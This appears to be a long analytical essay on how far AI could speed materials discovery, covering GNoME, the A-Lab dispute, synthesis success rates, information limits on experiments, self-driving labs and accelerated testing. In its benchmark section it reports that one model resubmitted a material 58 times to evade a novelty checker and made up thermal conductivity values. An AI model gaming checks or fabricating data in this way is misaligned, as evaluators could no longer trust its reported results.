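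Quantum computers may matter less than titotal hoped, at least at first. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of using quantum and ordinary computers on seven difficult molecular systems. Ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of them, even if an hour on a large quantum computer cost only $7,000. For the seventh, the FeMo-cofactor, which computer is cheaper depends on which ordinary method one uses and how one extrapolates its results.

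In the same study, Koh and colleagues found that published reference energies for two models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, were about 0.87 and 0.60 eV too high. This kind of calculation can settle on the wrong state and still pass the usual strict test for having finished. Such methods had worked well on many other molecules, so past success does not guarantee that they will work on a new material. A different method exposed the mistake without any experiment, so an AI could catch some of these errors by solving each problem in several independent ways. If all of them made the same approximation, it would still need a measurement to find the error.

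### What the equation leaves out

Even a perfect solution of the Schrödinger equation would describe only the atoms specified in the equation. titotal gives the example of someone holding up a block of silicon and asking for its band gap. The band gap depends on whether the silicon is crystalline or glassy, which impurities it contains, and its temperature and pressure, none of which follow from the laws of physics.

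Tiny differences in composition can greatly change a material's properties. If phosphorus replaces one silicon atom in a million, the crystal has roughly five million times as many mobile electrons at room temperature as pure silicon. A computer can predict this effect very well from the phosphorus concentration, but someone has to measure that concentration or control it when making the crystal.

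Some of the largest disagreements between calculation and experiment that Großmann and colleagues examined arose because real samples differ from the idealised structures used in the calculations. Their calculation for a perfect crystal of one form of copper sulphide gave no band gap, while experiments have measured 1.1 to 1.2 eV. Slightly displaced atoms can open a small gap, and real samples are badly disordered and do not contain exactly two copper atoms for every sulphur atom. For a related copper compound, the light that a sample absorbs depends on how it was prepared and heated afterwards. A more accurate solver would not fix the prediction unless the calculation also modelled the sample realistically.

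The properties of structural metals such as M54 depend even more on how they were processed, because heat treatment changes the size and arrangement of the tiny crystals and particles inside. A computer could in principle simulate the whole process from the melt onwards, but it would need data on the furnace's actual temperatures and the impurities in that batch. Because the simulation would have to cover hours of cooling and trillions of trillions of atoms, it would rely on approximate models at several scales, each with its own errors.

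A superintelligence with its own laboratory could avoid some of this. It could purify its ingredients, as chip makers purify silicon, until the sample was close to the ideal crystal in the calculation. It could also calculate in advance how thousands of possible defects would affect a material, then look for the few that mattered. Analysing the composition and structure of a batch might take hours or days, while a creep test can take ten years. A good enough calculation could replace most creep tests, but it would still need the analysis as input.

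## How many AI-proposed materials have been made and used

Calculation already produces far more candidate materials than laboratories can check. In November 2023 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced that a program called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. DeepMind said this was equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. If prediction had been the slow part of developing new materials, many more should have been developed in the three years since then.

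### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

GNoME proposed crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network estimated how stable each would be. The team checked promising candidates with density functional theory (DFT) calculations and retrained the network on the results. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that the share of candidates passing the check rose from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent.

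"Stable" has a narrow meaning here. A compound tends to break down if a mixture of other compounds, with the same elements in the same proportions, has less energy. Researchers therefore calculate

Δ*E* = *E*(compound) − *E*(best competing mixture)

and call the compound stable if Δ*E* is zero or negative. All 2.2 million crystals passed this test against the Materials Project, a public database. About 380,000 still passed when they also had to compete with one another.

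The energies apply at absolute zero and include DFT's errors. In *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, Song, Pang and Cheng (2026) compared formation energies for crystals that appear in several databases. About two thirds agreed to within 0.05 eV per atom, but the worst tenth differed by more than 0.2 eV per atom, several times the usual margin for calling a compound stable. The choice of database can therefore affect whether a crystal counts as stable.

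By October 2024 other scientists had made 736 of GNoME's crystals, according to slides by DeepMind's Aykol (2024). That is about 0.2 per cent of the stable ones, but hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so it isn't a success rate. DeepMind told 404 Media that scientists had made hundreds of the crystals independently. This is good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right, but it doesn't show that they led anyone to those materials. In one case in Aykol's slides, chemists did use GNoME's predicted stabilities to guide the synthesis of new chlorides.

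Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two experienced materials chemists, examined part of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, possible to make and useful. They picked ten of the stable crystals at random and matched every one to a known structure. Nearly 42,000 entries, or 11 per cent of the list, contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. One entry had so much fluorine that some of it formed separate fluorine molecules within the crystal, which the chemists thought very unlikely at ordinary pressure.

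Their most serious objection was about how the atoms are arranged. Terbium and samarium atoms have the same charge in many compounds and are almost the same size, so they mix at random when a chemist heats them together. GNoME's calculations give each element its own positions in the crystal. A calculation at absolute zero can favour this order because it leaves out the effect of heat, which favours mixing. The list may therefore contain many "new" ordered crystals that, if made in a furnace, would be mixed crystals chemists already know.

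DeepMind stood by its claims and said it had deliberately reused known structures with different elements. This is a reasonable response to the complaint about novelty, since chemists also find new compounds by swapping similar elements. The objection about mixing remains, and only experiments can settle it for a particular crystal.

### The A-Lab's 17 days

At the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots run the experiments and software uses each result to choose the next. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave the lab a list of compounds calculated to be stable or nearly stable. Its software had no published recipe for any of them.

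A model trained on published syntheses looked for similar compounds and suggested up to five recipes for each target, and a second model chose the temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and identified it by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off the rows of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks that depends on its structure. If less than half of the product was the target, the software identified which intermediate compounds had hindered the reaction and tried different ingredients.

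Szymanski and colleagues originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the diffraction patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known versions of the target crystals, with elements mixed together where the A-Lab had aimed for an ordered arrangement. Ordered crystals usually produce extra peaks in the diffraction pattern, but these can be faint or absent when the elements have similar numbers of electrons. The A-Lab's software had often accepted the ordered structure when a known one fitted just as well or better.

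In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of this criticism in *Author Correction*. They said that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data and, after checking the patterns by hand, classed four others as inconclusive. That left 36 successes out of 57, or 63 per cent.

Szymanski and colleagues still count a partly mixed version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues say that anyone claiming a new ordered crystal must prove that it is ordered. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the A-Lab showed that a machine can run a synthesis campaign guided by diffraction. The A-Lab is much weaker evidence that a machine can discover materials.

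The corrected results also show that calculated stability is a poor guide to how easily a compound can be made. Only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes produced their target, and targets calculated to be more stable were not clearly easier to make. A reaction can get stuck at an intermediate compound even when the final product would have lower energy. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make, slow reactions hindered 11, and errors in the calculations probably explained three.

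People made two more of the targets by regrinding the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Regrinding is standard practice, but the A-Lab's software did not include it as an option. A superintelligence would already know such techniques, so its success rate with the same furnaces should be higher.

### How often the predictions come true

The best recent test of the large databases is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), by Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and reheated some samples at 1,000 degrees for a week. Six compounds formed in a predicted structure, three of them clearly new. Another formed a previously unreported structure that differed from the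 predicted one. Ten came out as mixed versions of the predicted crystals, and most of the others separated into several compounds.

The results of such tests vary a lot. In a 2015 paper, Gautier and colleagues predicted compounds in a single chemical family with 18 outer electrons per formula unit. They tried to make 16 and succeeded with 15, none of which anyone had reported before. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 sulphides and selenides and made none.

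Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, trained a model to predict which crystals a laboratory could make. They started with 4.4 million candidates and ran 24 experiments, but could not analyse eight of the samples because they stuck to their crucibles. Of the other 16 samples, seven contained the target material. Only one of those seven materials was completely new, and it apparently made up 3.3 per cent of its sample.

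| Test | Compounds tested | Target formed | Formed and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Szymanski and colleagues, corrected | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the groups defined success differently and made the compounds in different ways. A compound that does not form in an electric arc might form by a slower method. But the best result came from a family of compounds whose chemistry people already understood well, and Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest this may explain the result.

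Their results suggest that better selection would help. They scored the targets with a model that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely the elements are to mix. All six compounds that formed as predicted had a probability of 20 per cent or less, while nine of the ten that came out mixed had a probability above 50 per cent. Discarding the high scorers would have avoided most of those failures without losing any of the successes.

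Comparing the Florida test with Gautier's gives a rough idea of how many attempts a better understanding of chemistry could save. At three successes in 34 attempts, a laboratory needs about 11 attempts for each new compound, while at 15 in 16 it needs about one. A superintelligence that understood all of chemistry as well as people understand Gautier's family of compounds might therefore cut the number of attempts about tenfold. It could not cut the number much further, because a laboratory still has to make each compound at least once. Better recipes would reduce the work further, because the A-Lab tried about six recipes for every target.

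### From a wanted property to a measured sample

Microsoft's MatterGen, a generative model, takes a desired property, such as heat conduction or resistance to compression, and proposes crystals that might have it. Khan (2026), in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery*, reports that its proposals were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier generative models.

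In a demonstration, MatterGen's task was to design a crystal with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression from all sides, of 200 gigapascals. Researchers made one of the proposed materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen (TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub>). According to Microsoft, they measured a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals, about 15 per cent below the target.

But the material was not new. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* identifies the sample as a mixed crystal that chemists first described in 1971. It was also in MatterGen's training data. Tantalum and chromium share positions in the real crystal, but MatterGen had given each element its own positions, so the computer had not matched the two structures.

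Song and colleagues suspected that this happens often, so they matched the contents of 55 databases and found 14.6 million distinct crystals, of which about 357,000 came from experimental databases. They compared the output of generative programs with this collection and found that between 55 and 100 per cent of the structures were not new. Their test is strict because it also rejects a compound with a new combination of elements if a known crystal has the same proportions and symmetry. Many compounds that chemists regard as new would fail it too.

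An engineer may not care whether a material is new. Song and colleagues also used machine learning to predict missing properties of crystals already in the databases, and found 62,473 promising candidates for four uses. One was a rhenium nitride that researchers had already made under high pressure. They had measured its bulk modulus at 428 gigapascals, more than twice MatterGen's target, but the measurement wasn't in any of the 55 databases. This supports the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that a good reasoner could find valuable answers in old data. But only 580 of the 62,473 candidates came with evidence that anyone had made them.

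*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) describes a better example of a prediction that worked. An AI agent called ElementsClaw searched 2.4 million crystals and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. The research team chose one of them, Zr<sub>3</sub>ScRe<sub>8</sub>, and made an almost pure sample. It had the predicted structure, with scandium replacing some of the zirconium, and experiments confirmed that it was a superconductor. This is a modest step because the compound closely resembles ones the team had already tested.

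### Good crystals and bad recipes

Newer language models can run much of the computer search themselves. In 2026 Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven of them on finding materials for chips built in layers. These chips would use less energy because data would travel shorter distances, but they overheat when the insulation between the layers conducts heat badly. Each proposed material had to conduct heat well, have a low dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly an insulator responds to an electric field), be stiff enough and keep its structure when its atoms vibrated.

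All seven models found materials that passed these tests in computer calculations. Together they produced more than 500, and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. Each model also had to write a recipe for making its material as a thin film. Another language model graded the recipes using criteria from human specialists, who also checked its grading. Only one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was good enough for a reviewer to try.

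The others were mostly very bad. The grader found critical flaws in 81 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes, 88 per cent of those from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and all 43 from Kimi K3. The most common flaw was having no reasonable way to form the right crystal, and some recipes would have been dangerous to try.

Some of the models also cheated, which is easier when nobody has to produce a sample. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, which the novelty checker did not flag as duplicates. In another run, it made up thermal conductivity values.

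Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe, so the benchmark has not yet led to a measured sample. A recipe that looks bad might occasionally work, and newer models may write better recipes. Thin films are hard to make, so the models might do better with ordinary powders. Still, the models that did well when a computer could check the answer did badly when it depended on what happens in a laboratory.

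### The wait before a material is used

All the tests in the table stopped once the researchers had identified the compound. Getting a compound into a product takes much longer. The secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society puts the usual time from laboratory discovery to engineering use at 10 to 20 years (Zhan 2026, *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily). In 2011 the United States started the Materials Genome Initiative, a programme of shared data and calculation that aimed to cut that time by more than half. China later set a similar target. More than a decade later, the secretary-general says, neither the time nor the cost has generally halved.

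Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Materials Informatics*, are more positive. They put the traditional wait at 10 to 30 years and credit the American programme with cutting the time to discover a material from over two decades to under ten years. The two accounts may cover different stages, since a material needs more work after discovery before it can be used. By NIST's dates, M54 steel took about nine years from proposal to production, so some projects already take less time than usual.

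A professor at Northwestern University tells Zhan that an alloy that once took 20 years to develop might now take between six months and three years, but the article gives no example of an alloy developed that quickly. Even if he is right about development, makers of aircraft parts would still have to qualify the alloy.

Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, said at a conference in late 2026 that AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years, but that he had not seen any major breakthrough. Another scientist in the same article pointed out that chemists already have over 100,000 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases. He thinks the important problem is keeping the existing ones working in the presence of water and impurities, and that finding another 100,000 would not solve it.

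A well-known 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to show that AI was already speeding up industrial materials research. He said the data came from a large American company. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper's figures are therefore not evidence either way, and older articles that rely on them need correcting.

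### Why mathematics moved faster

Nothing in materials science this year looks like the recent progress in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), examines the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Nobody has compiled a similar list for materials, so an exact comparison is impossible.

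One possible explanation is that mathematical claims take less time and money to check. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) notes that mathematicians establish claims by proof rather than by physical experiment. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Discovered Materials says that one thin-film experiment takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. A predicted crystal is also more like a conjecture than a theorem, because somebody still has to test whether the prediction is right.

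The A-Lab dispute shows that results can be hard to check even after the experiment, whereas a wrong step in a formal proof does not usually cause this kind of argument. The robots made and measured real powders, yet specialists disagreed for more than two years about what the powders were.

There is also evidence against another possible explanation, that AI companies have put more money and effort into mathematics. Materials research has attracted plenty of both. In July 2026 the British company CuspAI raised $450 million to look for new materials with AI, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported in *贝索斯用AI寻找下一块硅* (2026). DeepMind had also announced GNoME more than two years before the run of mathematical results that djbinder counted. The benchmark is further evidence because it compared two parts of the same task, and the same models with the same funding found hundreds of crystals but only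 one plausible recipe.

Companies could still make a large difference by spending money on laboratories. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try all of GNoME's 380,000 crystals, but 100 laboratories would need about three. If each crystal took six recipes and each recipe cost, say, $300, the experiments would cost around $700 million. The largest AI companies could afford that, though few would want to pay for thousands of actinium compounds. The explanations based on investment and cheap checking therefore overlap, because the investment would have to pay for expensive checks.

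The third explanation is that materials results are coming but have not had time to appear. This must be true of products. New materials usually take 10 to 20 years to come into use, so if GNoME's 2023 predictions included a useful crystal, it would probably come into use between 2033 and 2043. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the quality of the predictions from the lack of GNoME products in 2026.

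The delay is a weaker answer to Novoselov, because scientists can recognise a laboratory breakthrough long before anyone sells it. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich reported a ceramic that appeared to lose its electrical resistance at an unusually high temperature. Other laboratories confirmed it within months, and the two won the Nobel Prize the following year. Three years would have been enough for a discovery like that to come out of GNoME's list. Too little time has passed to expect one from the much more capable models of 2026, because a laboratory might not yet have had a furnace free for an experiment that one of them suggested in the summer.

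Expensive checking explains more of the gap than the other two. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, identify scarce data and the complexity of synthesis as obstacles, and expensive checking is part of the reason data are scarce. An AI can generate and check millions of mathematical examples to learn from, but it learns whether a recipe for a material works only when somebody tries it.

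This gives some support to people who think experiments limit how fast materials science advances. A more capable model like GNoME would mainly lengthen the list of candidates. The results from Gautier's compounds and the Florida test suggest that a better chemist could shorten the list by recognising which crystals will form and how to make them. Current models are still bad at working out how to make them, so the recent record may be weak evidence about a system that had mastered both skills.

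## How few experiments are needed, and how fast they can run

A superintelligence that had mastered chemistry would still have to test its remaining candidates. The time this took would depend partly on how much it could learn from each test, which information theory limits.

### Twenty questions about a million materials

Suppose exactly one of a million candidate materials will do a certain job, and each is equally likely to be the one. By the principle in *That Alien Message*, 20 perfect yes-or-no tests could find it if each test rules out half the remaining candidates.

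Few real tests divide a list so neatly. To compare them, researchers calculate how much each test should reduce their uncertainty. They measure uncertainty in bits, using a quantity called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that candidate *i* is the right one. A million equally likely candidates have an entropy of 19.9 bits. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

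gain = *H*(before) − Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) *H*(after result *y*).

The average covers every possible result *y*, weighted by its probability *P*(*y*). A perfect yes-or-no test gives one bit of information if the two answers are equally likely, and less if they are not.

Unreliable tests raise the total less than one might expect. If each result is right 90 per cent of the time, a yes-or-no test can gain at most

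1 + 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 = 0.53 bits.

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) applies this limit to sorting a list by unreliable comparisons, and the limit also holds for picking out one material. Dividing 19.9 by 0.53 gives a minimum of about 38 tests. Guaranteeing a small chance of error takes some extra tests, as *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) explains for a similar search.

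Uneven splits are a much bigger problem. According to *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016), the best strategy may need arbitrarily complex questions, such as whether the right material is one of a particular 500,000. Usually no experiment can answer such a question. A chemist can't mix 500,000 powders and see whether the mixture conducts electricity, because the powders would react with each other. Testing a single candidate out of a million provides only about 0.00002 bits of information. If each failure revealed nothing about the other candidates, finding the right one would take around 500,000 tests on average.

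Most real searches fall in between, because similar materials tend to behave alike, so one failure makes others like it less promising. If every test were error-free and had a 5 per cent chance of a "yes", each would provide 0.29 bits of information on average, and the search would take about 70 tests. Some measurements provide much more information than a yes or no. A reading with 1,000 equally likely values could supply up to ten bits, and an X-ray pattern contains many readings.

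Theory saves the most experiments when each test rules out few candidates. Suppose good calculations cut the list from a million candidates to 1,000. With perfect tests, which each eliminate half the remaining candidates, the number needed falls only from 20 to 10. Testing candidates one by one, the average falls from 500,000 to 500. Testing new compounds is usually closer to going one by one, so a superintelligence's knowledge of chemistry could save a great many experiments. It would have to be right about which candidates to discard, though, because testing the rest would not find a material it had wrongly removed.

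### The loop of a self-driving laboratory

Many self-driving laboratories choose their experiments by Bayesian optimisation. Software fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to all the results so far. For any recipe that nobody has tried, the surrogate gives a predicted result *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*. A second formula then scores every recipe. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery*, review several such formulas, of which one of the simplest is

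score = *μ* + *κσ*.

The number *κ* sets how much the software favours uncertain recipes. Suppose it predicts a strength of 900 megapascals for one alloy, give or take 20, and 850 for another, give or take 60. With *κ* at 1, the software chooses the first alloy, which scores 920 to the second's 910, but with *κ* at 2 it chooses the second, which scores 970 to 940 because it has more chance of being surprisingly strong. Robots make and measure the chosen alloy, and the software adds the result to its data and chooses again. Scragg (2026), in *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials*, describes the aim as finding the conditions with the greatest expected information gain towards a goal.

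*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for each step at a newer laboratory related to the A-Lab. Its robots work in a box filled with nitrogen because the ingredients spoil in damp air. Over 53 days in late 2025, the laboratory made 352 samples of lithium chlorides that might carry charge in solid-state batteries.

AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 read the earlier results and proposed 263 of the samples, while people designed the rest. For each sample, robots took about 19 minutes to weigh out the powders and 20 minutes to mix them. The powders then spent an average of 21 hours in a furnace. Robots needed another 37 minutes to grind the product and prepare it for X-ray diffraction. People sealed each sample under plastic film before it went to the diffraction instrument outside the box. Inside the box, a press squeezed powder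 between two steel rods while another instrument measured how easily lithium ions moved through it. The agents received both results and proposed the next batch.

In one case, an agent designed an experiment to find out why a modified iron compound conducted better. The modified version, which had added indium and less lithium, conducted more than twice as well as the original, but the agent could not tell whether the gaps left by the missing lithium were helping or an impurity containing indium was. It proposed a sample with less lithium and no indium. This conducted nearly four times as well as the original, which pointed to the gaps. Another agent then made the same change to a manganese compound and improved its conductivity about 30-fold. Chemists had already reported a similar manganese compound, so this was a rediscovery, but the agents reached it in very few steps.

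The campaign as a whole is weaker evidence that the agents learned. Fei and colleagues counted a sample as a success if it was pure enough and conducted well enough. One of the agents' first 75 samples succeeded (1.33 per cent), compared with four of their last 75 (5.33 per cent), and chance could easily explain the difference. The agents also often suggested that the arrangement of the metal atoms explained a result, but the laboratory had no instrument to check this, and a superintelligence working there would have had the same problem.

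The laboratory's two furnaces hold six samples each, so they could have heated about 727 samples in 53 days, but they heated a little under half that many. Samples can share a furnace only if they need identical heating, and some time presumably went on repairs, measurements and planning. If the robots do one job at a time, adding furnaces could raise the maximum only from about 14 samples a day to about 19, because the robots spend 76 minutes on each sample.

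*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the original A-Lab iterates about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Most of the gain must come from handling many samples around the clock, because powder reacts no faster when a robot loads the furnace. A jammed rack or a spilled sample can still stop the work at night. Sisson reports that a graduate student then gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.

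Small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If a sample needs 50 robot movements and one movement in 1,000 goes wrong, about 5 per cent of samples will be affected. Losses can be much higher. Prein and colleagues could not analyse eight of their 24 samples. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) gives no failure rate for a new British system, but the system's developers name reliability as a key challenge, particularly when robots have to work with both liquids and hot furnaces. A superintelligence could probably prevent many of these failures, since doing so mostly takes better machines and software.

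### How many experiments the algorithms save

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 comparisons from 42 studies. Many of these report an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments an ordinary method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6, and the range was 1.3 to 100.

The highest figure came from a search for a good metal film, where an algorithm did as well in 100 experiments as random choice did in 10,000. Those experiments were simulated with a model fitted to earlier measurements. Most of the comparisons are similar, with software choosing from existing results. The seven comparisons classed as real experiments in the review have a higher median, 18, but three of them come from one group's work on the toughness of a single kind of structure.

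Most of the studies also compared the algorithm with random choice, which is easy to beat. In a rare comparison with people, 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser searched the same set of recorded results for a reaction's best conditions. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could draw on their knowledge of chemistry. The optimiser had overtaken them by the 15th experiment, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In a simpler simulated problem, with only the temperature to choose, people needed 13 or 14 attempts and the algorithm needed ten.

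These results suggest that, compared with skilled people, today's algorithms reduce the number of experiments by less than the median of 6 implies. A superintelligence should do better than either, since it would make early choices as good as the chemists' and then search as methodically as the optimiser. The reported savings also tend to grow with the number of variables to be chosen at once, such as ingredients, temperatures and times, and people find problems with many variables especially hard.

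Some problems are hard for any search method. Adesiji and colleagues simulated materials whose performance had a single, increasingly sharp peak. The number of experiments the optimiser needed rose in proportion to the peak's steepness. When a peak is very sharp, almost all results are equally bad, so they don't help the optimiser choose where to look next. Noise made the sharpest peaks much harder to find. A superintelligence looking for something as rare as a room-temperature superconductor might therefore gain more from a good theory than from a clever search method.

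The savings may not carry over from one problem to the next, either. Scragg points out that most self-driving laboratories learn how the settings of one machine affect one measure of performance. A different furnace with the same settings may heat the sample differently. He wants laboratories to record the actual conditions, measure basic properties and deliberately make some bad samples. Semiconductors' properties, for example, depend heavily on missing or misplaced atoms, which instruments generally can't observe directly and theory can't fully predict. Working out their effects would take more samples at first, but might reduce the number of experiments needed for many later materials.

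Current language models do not always learn from the experiments they choose. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Gupta and colleagues randomly shuffled the results they gave to such models. The models often went on choosing the same experiments, so the measurements had little effect on their choices. Newer models may be better at this, and the agent that removed the indium was clearly responding to its data.

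### Experiments that cannot run side by side

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* also states that physical experiments, not the AI's reasoning, now take up most of the time in science that can run only a few valuable experiments. Hur and Lee did not measure this but inferred it from earlier AI systems that could plan research at close to human productivity. Their short workshop paper, from July 2026, proposes a laboratory that they are still building. The timings from Fei and colleagues are better evidence. Their cycle included 21 hours of heating, and a language model usually needs only minutes to propose a batch, so even an instant answer would hardly have shortened the cycle.

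Hur and Lee plan to save time partly by replacing slow measurements with quick ones. Within one family of alloys, for example, a hardness test is quick and gives a good idea of strength. The test can miss hidden pores that would make the metal break early, so their software would request a slower test whenever the strength estimate was uncertain.

A laboratory can also save time by running experiments side by side, until it reaches the ones that have to wait for earlier results. Suppose that a project needs *N* experiments, each lasting a time *t*, and that the laboratory can run *L* at once. If the experiments fall into at least *R* rounds, each depending on the one before, the project takes roughly

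*T* = *t* × max(*R*, *N*/*L*).

If 1,000 day-long experiments must be done in 20 rounds of 50, one after another, a laboratory that can run ten at once needs 100 days. A laboratory that can run 50 at once needs 20 days, and so does one that can run 5,000.

Searching a list of candidates can take very few rounds of tests. The 20 perfect tests for picking one material from a million could all run at the same time if someone numbered the candidates in binary and used each test to find one digit of the right material's number. Similarly, ten steel mills could produce the ten batches needed for a strength handbook in the same week.

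Fixing a process that does not work usually takes more rounds. A close relative of the best conductor that Fei and colleagues made performed poorly at first because its ingredients had not fully reacted at 450 degrees. An agent raised the temperature to 500 and then 550. Each step meant another wait for the furnace, although the laboratory could have tried all three temperatures at once by making a few extra samples. Another promising material contained an unwanted second compound. Nobody knew what would remove it without losing the high conductivity, so the agents could not try every fix at once. They tried repeatedly and had not succeeded when the campaign ended.

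Tests of how long things last can belong to either group. If a chip is equally likely to fail in any hour of its life, engineers can learn as much about the failure rate by running 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours as by running chips one after another for 114 years. But many products wear out gradually. Engineers would learn almost nothing about the condition of a tyre after 1,000 kilometres by driving 1,000 new tyres for one kilometre each. To shorten such a test, they have to make the wear happen faster.

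### Ten years in 38 days

Heat speeds up many kinds of chemical decay. If the decay has to cross an energy barrier *E*, called its activation energy, a hot test speeds it up by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*<sub>use</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>test</sub>)],

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, decay at 85°C is about 96 times as fast as at 25°C. Ten years of ordinary use therefore takes about 38 days in an oven.

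The result depends heavily on the activation energy, as the same 38-day test shows.

| Activation energy | Time at 25°C represented by 38 days at 85°C |
|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 9 months |
| 0.5 eV | 2.7 years |
| 0.7 eV | 10 years |
| 0.9 eV | 37 years |

This is dangerous when a product can fail in more than one way. Suppose its main form of decay has an activation energy of 0.7 eV, but a slow leak in its seal has one of 0.3 eV and would ruin it after two years. The product would pass the 38-day test, because the test would have aged the leak by only nine months. The test can also reject a good product. A plastic part that would last for decades at room temperature might soften at 80°C and fail in the oven.

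Engineers can look for such problems by testing at several temperatures. If the logarithm of the decay rate plotted against 1/*T* gives a straight line, the same mechanism is probably at work throughout. These tests can run side by side, but the coolest one takes the longest. At 55°C, ten years of decay with an activation energy of 0.7 eV takes about ten months. Sensitive instruments can shorten the tests by detecting the first traces of damage before the product fails.

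A superintelligence could help by calculating the activation energies and listing the ways a product might fail. An error of 0.1 eV in an activation energy would change the estimated lifetime by nearly a factor of two, which is often tolerable, but overlooking a failure mode such as the leak would be much worse. A superintelligence could therefore reduce years of testing to weeks for well-understood materials, while unfamiliar ones would still need some longer tests.

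### Small samples and slow preparation

Small samples can also make experiments faster. The time heat takes to spread through an object grows as the square of its thickness. If a thick metal bar takes 20 minutes to heat through, a piece 100 times thinner takes about a tenth of a second. Atoms spread through solids in much the same way, so where their movement is the slow step, powder with grains ten times finer can react about 100 times faster. That would cut a 21-hour reaction to about 13 minutes. Chemists would still have to grind the powder that finely and keep the grains from clumping.

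Small mechanical parts can also move back and forth much more often than large ones, so an engineer could test a microscopic bearing for wear much faster than a large one. A billion cycles take about 15 months at 25 a second, but only 17 minutes at a million a second. Forecasts based on drug trials or aircraft parts don't account for this advantage in developing very small machines.

Preparing the sample often removes much of the advantage of a faster test. If making and measuring a device takes four hours and testing it takes one second, a faster test saves almost no time. Scientists who study surfaces atom by atom commonly spend a day or more pumping out and baking a vacuum chamber after opening it. A hotter furnace does not always save time. Many of the chlorides that Fei and colleagues worked with melt easily and give off vapour when hot, so more heat could change the sample's composition.

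Researchers can make thousands of tiny devices on one chip in the same four hours. This gives them many more results per round, but the next round still has to wait four hours. Short rounds would greatly change a forecast like Cotra's. The 500 week-long rounds in the earlier example took nearly ten years, but at four hours each they would take 12 weeks. Whether molecular machines could ever be developed in such short rounds depends on how people would make and inspect them.

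### Building more laboratories

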